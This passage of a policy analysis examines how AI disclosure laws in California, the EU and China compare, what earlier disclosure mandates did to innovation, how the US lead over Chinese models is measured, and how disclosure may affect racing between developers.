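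Chinese regulators can also ask a company to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. This is closer to the EU's technical documentation requirements than to anything in SB 53. Since November 2025, companies that run networks in China have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents, in most cases within four hours. A direct loss of 5 million yuan (about $700,000) is enough to make an incident significant, compared with the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

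| Information | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | AI Office; public summary where necessary | No comparable duty |
| Tests before release | Public summary, on catastrophic risk | AI Office, on systemic risk | Regulator, mainly on content |
| Training data | Public summary | Public summary; more to the AI Office on request | Regulator, on request |
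| Incidents | Emergency agency, usually within 15 days | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days | Regulator, usually within 4 hours for cybersecurity |

The Chinese public sees little more than a list of registered services, which had 302 entries at the end of 2024 and tells a foreign rival almost nothing. An American developer's public documents therefore tell a Chinese rival slightly more than the developer learns in return. However, Chinese companies that voluntarily publish weights and technical reports reveal far more than either government requires.

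Some Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises about severe risks. In 2024, Zhipu joined the Seoul commitments and so promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but it doesn't appear to have met that deadline. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments on testing, security and transparency. Breaking these promises carries no legal penalty, much like breaking the ones American developers made before SB 53.

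### Enforcement against foreign developers

Before California's Attorney General could act against a Chinese developer for publishing nothing, he would have to prove that it had crossed the American threshold. He could estimate the figure from a model's published specifications. For a closed model such as ByteDance's, he would need outside estimates or company records, and a Californian subpoena may be hard to enforce in Beijing. The Legislature seems to have anticipated the problem, because it told the Department of Technology to consider how easily outsiders can verify whether a developer is covered.

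California's attorney general would then have to collect the fine. Alibaba lists shares in New York and has American customers, so it would have reason to avoid a dispute, but the maximum penalty of $1 million is less than a thousandth of a percent of its revenue. DeepSeek and Moonshot have less to lose in the United States. SB 53 doesn't let the state block a model, and even if it did, American companies could keep running weights they had already downloaded. Those companies wouldn't take over the developer's duties, since they didn't train the model.

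European regulators have more leverage because they can restrict a model's sale as well as fine its provider. DeepSeek's dealings with Italy suggest this leverage works unevenly. In January 2025, the company told Italy's privacy regulator that it didn't operate in the country and that European law didn't apply to it. The regulator disagreed and ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. A year later, DeepSeek agreed with Italy's competition authority to give users clearer warnings about false answers. Neither case concerned the AI Act, and the Commission hasn't announced any action against a Chinese developer under the Act's disclosure duties.

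Enforcement probably differs more than the laws themselves do. American developers have offices, staff and customers in the states that regulate them, as OpenAI's subpoenas and lawsuits show, while a Chinese developer can often ignore a state official with few consequences. But this gives the Chinese developer only a limited advantage. If SB 53's paperwork sets an American developer back 12 hours, a Chinese rival gains at most 12 hours by skipping the paperwork, minus the time it spends on its own government's requirements.

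## What disclosure mandates did to innovation in other industries

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and covers only a handful of companies, so nobody can yet measure statistically whether it has slowed American developers or helped Chinese ones. Economists have had more time to study mandates on company accounts, patents and drug trials. Those mandates cover thousands of firms and affect some much more than others, because of exemptions or differences between countries. Researchers can therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among strongly affected firms with the change among similar firms that the rule barely affected.

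### Why firms keep information to themselves

The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia modelled the decision to disclose in 1983. In his model, a firm that discloses information suffers a loss, which economists call a proprietary cost, for example because rivals use the information. Silence also hurts the firm, because investors assume that it is hiding bad news. The firm withholds information when the proprietary cost is greater than the harm from silence.

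Suppose investors know that firms are worth between zero and $100 million, with every value equally likely, and that disclosure costs a firm $10 million. Firms worth less than $20 million then stay silent, and investors value each of them at the average of $10 million. The cutoff is $20 million because a firm worth exactly that much gets $10 million whether or not it discloses. If disclosure were free, firms worth more than the silent average would disclose, which would lower the average and lead more firms to disclose, until almost none stayed silent. With the $10 million cost, a mandate affects only the silent fifth of firms, since the others would have disclosed anyway.

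Some evidence from drug companies supports the theory. *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) found that companies in more competitive markets were less likely to publish their clinical trial results. But companies can also cite proprietary costs when they want to hide something embarrassing. Verrecchia's model also takes the size of the cost as given, so it can't predict how much a particular mandate will hurt a firm or help its rivals.

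### Company accounts in Europe

European Union law requires limited-liability companies to publish their accounts, but countries may exempt smaller private companies from most of this requirement. Exempt companies typically publish only a short balance sheet with brief notes, while other companies publish their income statement and a management report on their strategy, risks and research. Exempt companies still have to prepare full accounts for their shareholders, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of publication separately from the cost of preparing accounts.

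Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, made this comparison using innovation surveys from up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018. Each country sets its own size limits for the exemption, and the same limit affects some industries more than others. For example, a limit based on employee numbers leaves more companies with the full duty in labour-intensive industries. To keep differences in company growth from distorting the results, the researchers applied every country's limits to the same Europe-wide distribution of company sizes in each industry.

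Where the share of companies that had to publish full accounts was 10 percentage points higher, the share that innovated was 1.8 points lower, a fall of about 5 percent from the average. The average company's spending on innovation was 16 percent lower. Total spending in the industry did not fall, because a few large companies spent more.

When a few companies do most of an industry's innovation spending, the average company's spending can fall by a large percentage even if the industry's total does not fall. Suppose nine companies each spend €100,000 on innovation and a tenth spends €10 million. If the nine cut their spending by 16 percent, their combined spending falls by €144,000, and the tenth can make up for it by spending about 1.4 percent more.

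Breuer and colleagues also found that a company's own disclosure duty reduced its innovation, while duties on its competitors, suppliers and customers increased it. The 1.8-point fall became 2.3 points when they held the benefit from other companies' disclosures constant. Companies developed fewer innovations of their own but imitated others about as much as before.

A second test comes from Germany, which barely enforced the publication rule until 2007. Only 5 to 10 percent of limited-liability companies complied before then, but more than 90 percent did after a reform introduced escalating fines. Breuer and colleagues compared local markets with many limited-liability companies to those with few, using data on more than 20,000 German companies from 2002 to 2013. Innovation fell more where the reform affected more companies, and this time total local spending on innovation fell too.

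The German losses were concentrated in markets with only a few, mostly small companies, some of which stopped innovating altogether. Companies' profit margins and their sales of products new to the market also fell. This suggests that competitors had learned from the companies' accounts which markets were profitable, or that customers had learned how much room they had to bargain.

The rule's design may partly explain the shift towards large companies. The largest European companies always had to publish, so when smaller ones had to do the same, the largest gained information without revealing any more. The estimates also leave out whatever companies in other countries learned from the accounts. This omission matters little for the typical company in the sample, which made only 2 percent of its sales abroad, but a lot for an argument about foreign rivals.

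### Earlier publication of US patent applications

Patent applications reveal much more about technology than financial accounts do. An American applicant must describe an invention fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it. Before the American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999, the description could stay secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. The Act required the office to publish most applications after 18 months, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate opposing the change and warning that it would harm inventors and reduce the flow of inventions.

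Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu tested this in *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2022) with 316,563 US applications from 1998 to 2003 that each had a "twin", an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office. The European office had always published applications after 18 months. Because both twins describe the same invention, its quality can't explain why the American one attracted more attention after the law changed.

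After the change, later patents cited the US patents 14.7 percent more often over ten years, and the citations came sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that inventors were wasting less effort duplicating existing inventions. The number of US patents rose by about 6 percent.

Companies also seem to have spent more on research. Publicly listed companies whose patent applications became public about 16 months sooner than other companies' raised their research spending by 4 percent (Hegde et al., 2023). This figure compares companies with one another, so it doesn't show how much total research spending changed.

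Kim and Valentine (2020), cited by Breuer and colleagues, found that mandatory patent disclosure imposed proprietary costs on some inventors while benefiting other companies. In return for disclosure, a granted patent lets its owner stop others from using the invention and, in some cases, claim royalties for use since publication. Applicants could also keep an application secret until the grant if they gave up foreign protection. Only about 8 percent did, so most evidently valued patents abroad more than the extra secrecy.

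Congress adopted earlier publication partly to help American inventors compete with foreign ones. Most other countries already published applications after 18 months, but American researchers couldn't see their foreign competitors' US applications until the patent office granted them. Members of Congress thought this put Americans "at a serious disadvantage". Hegde and colleagues found that citations rose most for foreign inventors' US patents, so Americans probably did learn more about foreign work. They could do so because foreign applicants had to publish too.

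### Clinical trial results

In 2007 Congress required drug companies to publish the design and results of their clinical trials, including the failures. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied what companies did with this information, using 24,608 yearly observations of company-sponsored drug projects from 2002 to 2012.

In 2004, the leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in a public database. University researchers depend on publication, so their trials became visible years before a 2007 law forced companies to reveal theirs. The law therefore revealed more about diseases studied mainly by companies than about other diseases, which served as the comparison group.

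Companies became about 5 percent more likely to suspend a project after the law passed, and the increase was larger for those diseases. They also started fewer new projects. Hsu and colleagues attribute this mainly to companies learning from rivals' failures. By one estimate, 96 percent of drug projects fail. Companies new to a disease had the least experience of their own and reacted more strongly.

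Fewer projects can be good or bad for patients. Companies directed more of their money to promising investments, and their drugs caused fewer serious side effects. But some abandoned projects might have produced useful drugs. Hsu and colleagues estimated that the public health loss from slower growth in projects and the gain from safer drugs were about the same size, each a little over 8 percent of the disease burden in the groups they compared.

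The law's effect might have been larger if more companies had obeyed it. Only about 22 percent of trials completed in 2009 had reported results as required, according to a study in the medical journal *BMJ* cited by the UCLA Anderson Review. In 2017 the Food and Drug Administration expanded and clarified the requirements. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, measures what happened next to Phase 2 trials, which give the first substantial evidence of whether a drug works.

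| Measure | Before 2017 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failed or inconclusive trials reported within two years | 60% | 75% |
| Successful trials reported within two years | 85% | 92% |
| Median time to complete a Phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial within a year | Nearly 70% | Under 50% |

More disclosure came with much slower development. This may be partly because companies were waiting for one another's results. After 2017, but not before, a company was less likely to start a trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results.

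Cunningham and colleagues explain the waiting with a model of two companies developing related drugs. Suppose a trial costs $30 million and has a 50 percent chance of a success worth $100 million. Starting now is worth $20 million on average (0.5 × 100 − 30). If one company instead waits for the other's result, its own chance of success rises to 90 percent if the other succeeds. If the other fails, its chance falls to 10 percent and it drops its trial. Waiting is worth $30 million on average (0.5 × (0.9 × 100 − 30)), or $27 million if the delay reduces this value by a tenth.

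The company should therefore wait if there is disclosure. Without disclosure, it would learn nothing by waiting and be left with $18 million, so it should start now. If both companies reason this way, each hopes the other will go first.

The slowdown in the table is weaker evidence than the German or patent results because it comes only from comparing trials before and after the rule. Rising costs or new technology could also have lengthened trials, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence that companies learn from one another is stronger, though the effects are fairly small. A one-standard-deviation increase in successes among drugs that work in a similar way raised the chance of a new Phase 2 trial by 1.65 percentage points, while the same increase in failures lowered it by 1.17 points.

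### How well the evidence fits frontier AI

| Mandate | What a rival can learn | What protects the disclosing firm | Can a foreign rival read without publishing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European accounts | Which markets are profitable | Exemptions for small companies | Yes, if it has no European company that must publish |
| US patent applications | How to make the invention | Exclusive rights after the grant | Only if it doesn't seek US patents |
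| US trial results | Whether a drug worked | Patents, and exclusive marketing rights after approval | Yes, if it develops drugs only for other markets |
| SB 53 | Safety procedures and summaries of test results | Redaction | Yes, if its models are below the threshold |

The patent study is the least useful guide to SB 53. A competitor can learn much less about building a product from a safety framework than from a patent application, so SB 53 is unlikely to bring the faster spread of technology found in the study, or the extra research that this spread seems to have encouraged. The developer also gets no exclusive right in return for publishing.

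The European financial accounts show that a document can hurt the company that publishes it even if it contains no technical secrets. The small German companies were probably hurt because their accounts revealed that their markets were profitable. Competitors already know that there is money in frontier AI without reading a system card. SB 53 also spares smaller developers its heavier duties, whereas small companies suffered most in Europe. Frontier AI does resemble the worst-affected German markets in having few firms, but those firms were small and had relied on going unnoticed, unlike OpenAI or Google. The 16 percent fall in spending is therefore not a sound estimate of the effect on them.

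Drug companies adjust their research in response to rivals' test results, and this is the finding that applies best to AI. An AI developer can decide that an experiment is worth paying for after seeing a rival's safety evaluation, just as a drug company can after seeing a rival's trial result. Drug companies learned mainly from drugs that worked in a similar way to their own, and the leading AI models also have a lot in common technically.

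But an AI laboratory can often test a rival's released model, which a drug company can't do with a rival's unapproved drug. In the example above, knowing the other company's result without delay raises the expected value of the project from $20 million to $30 million, so the information is worth $10 million. If a foreign laboratory already had a 90 percent chance of learning the result by using the model, the mandated report would add only $1 million.

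The slowdown in drug trials probably applies less well to frontier AI. A new drug can earn money for years, but a frontier model may have a better competitor within months. If waiting reduced the project's value by half rather than a tenth, waiting would be worth only $15 million even with full disclosure, and the company should start now.

None of the studies measures what happens when domestic companies must publish and their main foreign rivals need not. Economists usually count a leak as harmless if other firms gain as much as the disclosing firm loses. Suppose a disclosure costs one American developer $10 million and saves three rivals $5 million each. The industry gains $5 million overall, but if two of the rivals are Chinese, American companies lose a total of $5 million and Chinese companies gain $10 million. A finding that total innovation held steady, as in the European study, therefore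 doesn't show whether disclosure narrows one country's lead over another.

The 2.3-point fall in innovation is a better guide than the 1.8-point fall for a company whose rivals publish nothing, because the 1.8-point figure includes the benefit of reading other companies' accounts. American AI developers are somewhere between the two figures, since they can read one another's reports but few comparable documents from China.

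The patent evidence would become more relevant if a law made developers publish their methods, such as how they clean training data or organise AI agents to do research. But a developer would have no right to stop competitors from using those methods, and foreign developers outside the law would not have to publish theirs, whereas foreign inventors had to publish their US applications. For both reasons, the patent results would probably understate the harm to the developer.

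## Whether the lead over foreign rivals has changed since the laws took effect

Several organisations track how far Chinese frontier models trail American ones. Since SB 53's disclosure duties took effect in January 2026, the American lead has grown slightly on the broadest measure and shrunk on tests of hacking. But chips, spending and changes in the tests can move these figures by weeks or months, so comparing the lead before and after can't show what effect the laws had.

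### How to measure a lead in months

Researchers usually measure a lead by finding how long ago the leader first had a model as good as the laggard's current best. An alternative is to estimate how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's present level, which requires a forecast.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) applied both the backward-looking and forward-looking measures to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier on the backward-looking measure. On the forward-looking measure, Chinese models would need about 11 months from the April 2026 launch of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to match it.

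Measured back from Kimi K3's release, the American lead is a range because no American model had exactly the same score. Kimi K3 scored between GPT-5.3-Codex, released 5.3 months earlier, and the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months earlier. Fitting a trend line to each country's best models instead gives a lead of 6.1 months.

The size of the gap also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model. On its Capabilities Index, the average gap between the two dates was four months. It would be six months if the open model had to score strictly higher. The average difference in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured at the frontier since September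 2024.

### Which models and which tasks

Most leading open-weight models are now Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, and Meta released several of the strongest open models of 2023 and 2024. These differences between open models and Chinese models probably help explain why Epoch AI found open models only three months behind on average from January 2023 to October 2025, but Chinese models seven months behind from 2023 to the end of 2025. The Chinese gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

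Even for a single model, the estimated lag can vary by months depending on the tests used. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its April 2026 model, V4 Pro, matched American models that were about two months old. But DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated about eight months, using tests it had committed to in advance, two of which are not public.

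In CAISI's method, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). The agency then converts abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

Developers can train their models towards public tests, which inflates their scores. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warned that private tests may overstate the gap, because evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosts that may run them badly. CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's result.

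Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks and just under seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

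Sources disagreed most about Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the best American models at hacking. In 41 attempts to exploit a browser flaw, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The two agencies did not estimate the gap in months.

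The table shows the main estimates from 2026, including two later ones from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and one from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Source and date | Models that trail | Tasks | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open models | General index | 4 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
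| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3 | Epoch's general index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, weighted towards coding and agents | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Epoch AI, September | Best open models | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

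GLM-5.2 also looks closer on the Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the index to estimate that the model is 3.4 months behind, while CAISI's general comparison implies about six. People can therefore cite a credible estimate to argue either that the lead has vanished or that it is safe.

### Before and after the duties began

A fair comparison uses the same evaluator before and after the laws took effect. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models grew from three months to four after SB 53 took effect, which suggests that the leaders gained ground. AISI's estimate of the gap on hacking suggests that they lost ground, since it shrank from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months for the two models it tested in 2026.

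Both baselines include some models released after the European duties began on 2 August 2025, so neither fully represents the period before those duties. The baselines are better for SB 53, an American law that took effect in January 2026, but developers had begun work on many of the early 2026 models before then. If SB 53 slowed research, most of the effect would appear in later models.

In Epoch AI's published scores, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 7.7 points at the end of December 2025 and by almost exactly the same amount at the end of May 2026.

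The next table gives the lag in months for six models, each the best Chinese model on the index when it came out. The scores are from Epoch AI, except for Kimi K3, whose lag is based on scaling01's provisional estimate.

| Chinese model | Release | First American model at least as good | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | 28 May 2025 | o1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | o3 | 3.3 |
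| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | o3 | 7.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | GPT-5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

The average lag was 5.4 months for the three models before SB 53 and 5.8 for the three after it. If the same six models are divided at 2 August 2025 instead, the average rises from 4.3 months before that date to 6.2 after it. It is implausible that European regulation lengthened the American lead by those two or so months. The lag also fell from 8.0 months to 5.0 in the 13 days between GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, when no law changed.

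European enforcement began on 2 August 2026, so only the last two estimates in the earlier table come after it. They put open models six to seven months behind, which is more than Epoch AI's figure in May, but they cover narrower tasks. Two or three months is also too short for the start of enforcement to affect which models companies have trained.

### What else moved the lead

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which probably lengthens its lead. In December 2025, less than a month before SB 53 took effect, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Any chips that reached Chinese developers as a result would have shortened the lead in the same period when the law could have affected it.

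American spending has the opposite effect. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts US private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion, 23 times China's. The comparison leaves out Chinese government funds, which came to $184 billion between 2000 and 2023. Under the conversion used earlier for compliance costs, 10 percent more computing power puts a developer about three weeks ahead. That is about 40 times the 12-hour delay estimated for a company just over SB 53's revenue threshold, so a modest rise in American spending would hide the effect of the paperwork.

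Distillation could shorten the lead without any disclosure law. scaling01 found that Chinese developers' scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American ones since some point between August and October 2025. The European duties began at about the same time, but scaling01 suggests several other explanations, including distillation, training aimed at well-known tests, and the fact that catching up is easier than leading. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking.

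OpenAI's research pauses in the summer of 2026 also make it harder to measure the laws' effect on the lead. If a pause set the leading developer back by two weeks, that delay would be 28 times as long as the 12-hour estimate. The pauses also came close to the start of European enforcement, so the effects of the two would be hard to separate in any chart of the lead.

Companies can also hold back a finished model. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch on 7 April. Public comparisons usually date a model by its release, so any delay, whether from caution or paperwork, makes the measured lead smaller even if American researchers are already using the model.

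Finally, the same model can score differently in different editions of an index. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 on Epoch AI's index in an edition with models up to December 2025 and 153.7 in the May 2026 edition. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose by a similar amount, so the gap between them was nearly the same in both editions. But taking the two models' scores from different editions would add or remove about a month and a half from the apparent lead.

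CAISI's results have a similar problem. Its general estimate of the Chinese lag fell from about eight months in May to about six in July, but the July results list no test of abstract reasoning. In May, V4 Pro scored 46 percent on such a test, compared with 79 percent for GPT-5.5. Part of the apparent catch-up may come from dropping a test on which Chinese models did badly.

### The smallest effect anyone could see

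At 14 points of progress a year, a 12-hour setback is about 0.02 points on Epoch AI's index. The provisional score for Kimi K3 has a 90 percent confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2, which is 4.3 points wide, or nearly four months of progress. Some of this uncertainty affects every model alike, so researchers know the gap between two models more precisely than either score, but still not to within days.

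The six lags in the table give another estimate. They typically vary by about two months from one model to the next, for reasons such as who happened to release a model that week. With three models on each side of January 2026, a standard 95 percent interval for the change in the lead runs from a loss of about four months to a gain of about five. The data therefore rule out only a very large loss, and only if nothing else lengthened the lead at the same time. The rapid rise in American investment may well have lengthened it.

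More data would help, but not enough. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two averages takes about 16 × (*s*/*d*)² observations in each group, where *s* is the typical variation and *d* is the difference to be detected. If the lead typically varies by two months, detecting a one-month change would take 64 leading Chinese models before the law and 64 after it. Detecting a 12-hour change would take more than 200,000 on each side.

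Neither a Chinese model that nearly matches the American frontier nor a steady American lead is evidence of whether disclosure laws hold back American developers. The estimates of staff hours and launch delays involve guesswork, but they remain a better guide to small effects because they start from what the laws require companies to do.

### Designs that could do better

Comparing Meta, which refused to sign the European code in July 2025, with the American rivals that signed would at best measure the code's effect beyond that of the AI Act. Meta also reorganised its AI research that summer and hired heavily from competitors, so if its models improved faster afterwards, nobody could tell how much refusing to sign had contributed. The Chinese companies that haven't signed are a worse comparison group because they differ from the signatories in chips, funding and domestic regulation.

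Economists often study a rule by comparing companies just above its threshold with companies just below, which should otherwise be alike. AI has too few companies for this comparison, and outsiders don't know their training compute precisely. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 97 percent of the EU threshold. If that estimate is 4 percent too low, the model is above the threshold. A developer can also stop training just short of the threshold to avoid the duties, and then companies on the two sides would differ in how much they wanted to avoid regulation.

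Researchers also can't use the American laws' different start dates to measure their effects, as they could in other industries by comparing companies in a state where a law had taken effect with companies in a state where it hadn't. Every large AI developer serves all three states, so California's law already covers any company that researchers could use for comparison.

Researchers could also test for leakage by checking whether Chinese models improve faster on subjects that American system cards discuss in detail. But developers usually publish a system card on the day they release the model, so the timing of a rival's improvement would not show whether it learned from the card or from using the model.

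The most useful study would measure delays within companies rather than the lead itself. For each release, a developer could record the dates when it finished training, finished testing, completed its report and launched the model. If the report was regularly finished last, the law was probably causing delay, and the dates would show how many days. If engineers were still fixing the model after the report was done, the report did not delay the launch.

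Such records could show a delay of a day or two, which a comparison of national leads could not detect. They would not show how much time researchers lost or what rivals learned. Developers would also have to share them, ideally including those for releases before 2026. A company would be tempted to finish its reports late if it was campaigning against the law, or early if it had endorsed it.

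## How disclosure affects racing between firms

Racing means speeding up development or cutting safety work because a rival might reach the same goal first. Disclosure could make developers race more or less, and estimates of the national lead are too noisy to show which has happened. The available evidence comes from mathematical models, a behavioural experiment and the conduct of companies since 2025.

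A developer may rush its next model if disclosures reveal that a rival is close behind. But seeing rivals test carefully gives it less reason to fear that it will lose the lead by being cautious. Disclosure also shows customers, employees and officials which companies are cutting safety work, and they may punish those companies.

The balance depends partly on how much a firm gains by being the only one to cut corners. The table gives hypothetical payoffs to one of two firms.

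| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Firm is hasty | 3 | 2 |

If the firm thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, care is worth 4*p* and haste is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Care is the better choice once *p* exceeds two-thirds. A credible safety report that raised the firm's estimate of *p* from 50 to 80 percent would therefore lead it to switch from haste to care.

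If being the only hasty firm were worth 5 instead of 3, a firm would do better by being hasty however careful its rival was. Reassurance about the rival would then not slow the firm, and disclosure could slow it only by leading someone to punish its haste. A punishment of more than 2, in lost customers or fines, would make care the better choice whatever the rival did.

### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

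Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has four parts:

1. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*. The larger *μ* is, the more skill matters compared with skimping on safety.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
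3. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, which they call enmity, measures how much teams mind losing. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is 0.2 ahead. To win, the laggard must set its safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. Suppose also that losing is half as bad as a disaster (*e* = 0.5) and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The laggard could then win by setting its safety level just below 0.4, with almost a 0.4 chance of avoiding disaster. Staying behind is worth only 0.3 to it (a 0.6 chance that the leader avoids disaster, times 0.5 for losing safely), so it will lower its safety level to win.

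If the leader instead chooses a safety level of 0.4, the laggard's payoff is at most 0.2 if it overtakes and 0.2 if it stays behind, so it has no reason to challenge. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the laggard a reason to overtake is its lead divided by *e*. With a lead of 0.2, that level is 0.4 if losing is half as bad as a disaster (*e* = 0.5), which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If losing is just as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), the level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

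Armstrong and colleagues compare this with a case where each team knows only its own capability and a case where no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| How much teams mind losing (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
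| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues' summary of their result, that information increases the danger, is only partly right. Complete ignorance is the safest state in every row, but it isn't an option for frontier developers, who know roughly how good their own models are. The useful comparison is between the last two columns, where public information is sometimes safer, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. In the third row, it cuts the chance of disaster from 56 to 42 percent.

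Public information does more harm when capability varies widely. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low, and it wins only if its rival's is low too. Teams that know both capabilities take large risks whenever the two are close, even if both are very high. The chance that two teams are both in the bottom tenth of the capability range is 1 percent, but the chance that their capabilities differ by less than a tenth of the range is 19 percent.

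Adding competitors also makes public information more dangerous, because the leader is more likely to have someone close behind. With *e* and *μ* both at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 67 percent for two teams to 83 percent for five.

### When a small lead decides the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which the outcome is partly random. A state that leads by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77 percent when it is 6 and 98 percent when it is 20.

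When capabilities are public in this model, states that find they are far apart compete less, but those that find they are close cut safety to get ahead. In the main worked example, where losing is nearly as bad as a disaster (*e* = 0.9), public information is safer until *m* reaches about 6 and riskier after that. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's choice becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues found, so their result is the extreme case of this broader model.

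Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with four cases from history.

| | Rivals far apart | Rivals close |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities hidden | US–Soviet missile race: high risk | South Africa's secret nuclear programme: low risk |
| Capabilities public | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk | Space race: high risk |

In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about missiles they didn't have, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. They built more than 1,000 by 1965. Better information might have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 instead intensified competition by showing Americans that a rival they had underestimated was slightly ahead. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. Four hand-picked cases can illustrate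 a theory without testing it, and each has other possible explanations.

A small lead does not yet seem to decide the race in frontier AI. Developers have repeatedly overtaken one another, and customers can switch to a better model within months. On Emery-Xu and colleagues' account, these conditions favour public information. This could change if AI systems took over much of AI research, because a developer a few months ahead might then gain a permanent lead.

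### Capability and safety practice

All these results concern what firms know about capabilities, whereas SB 53 and the laws modelled on it mostly make developers reveal how they manage risk. Rivals can already use a released model, and public indexes rank models within days, so developers would have a general idea that a competitor is close even without these laws. The laws therefore cause little of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

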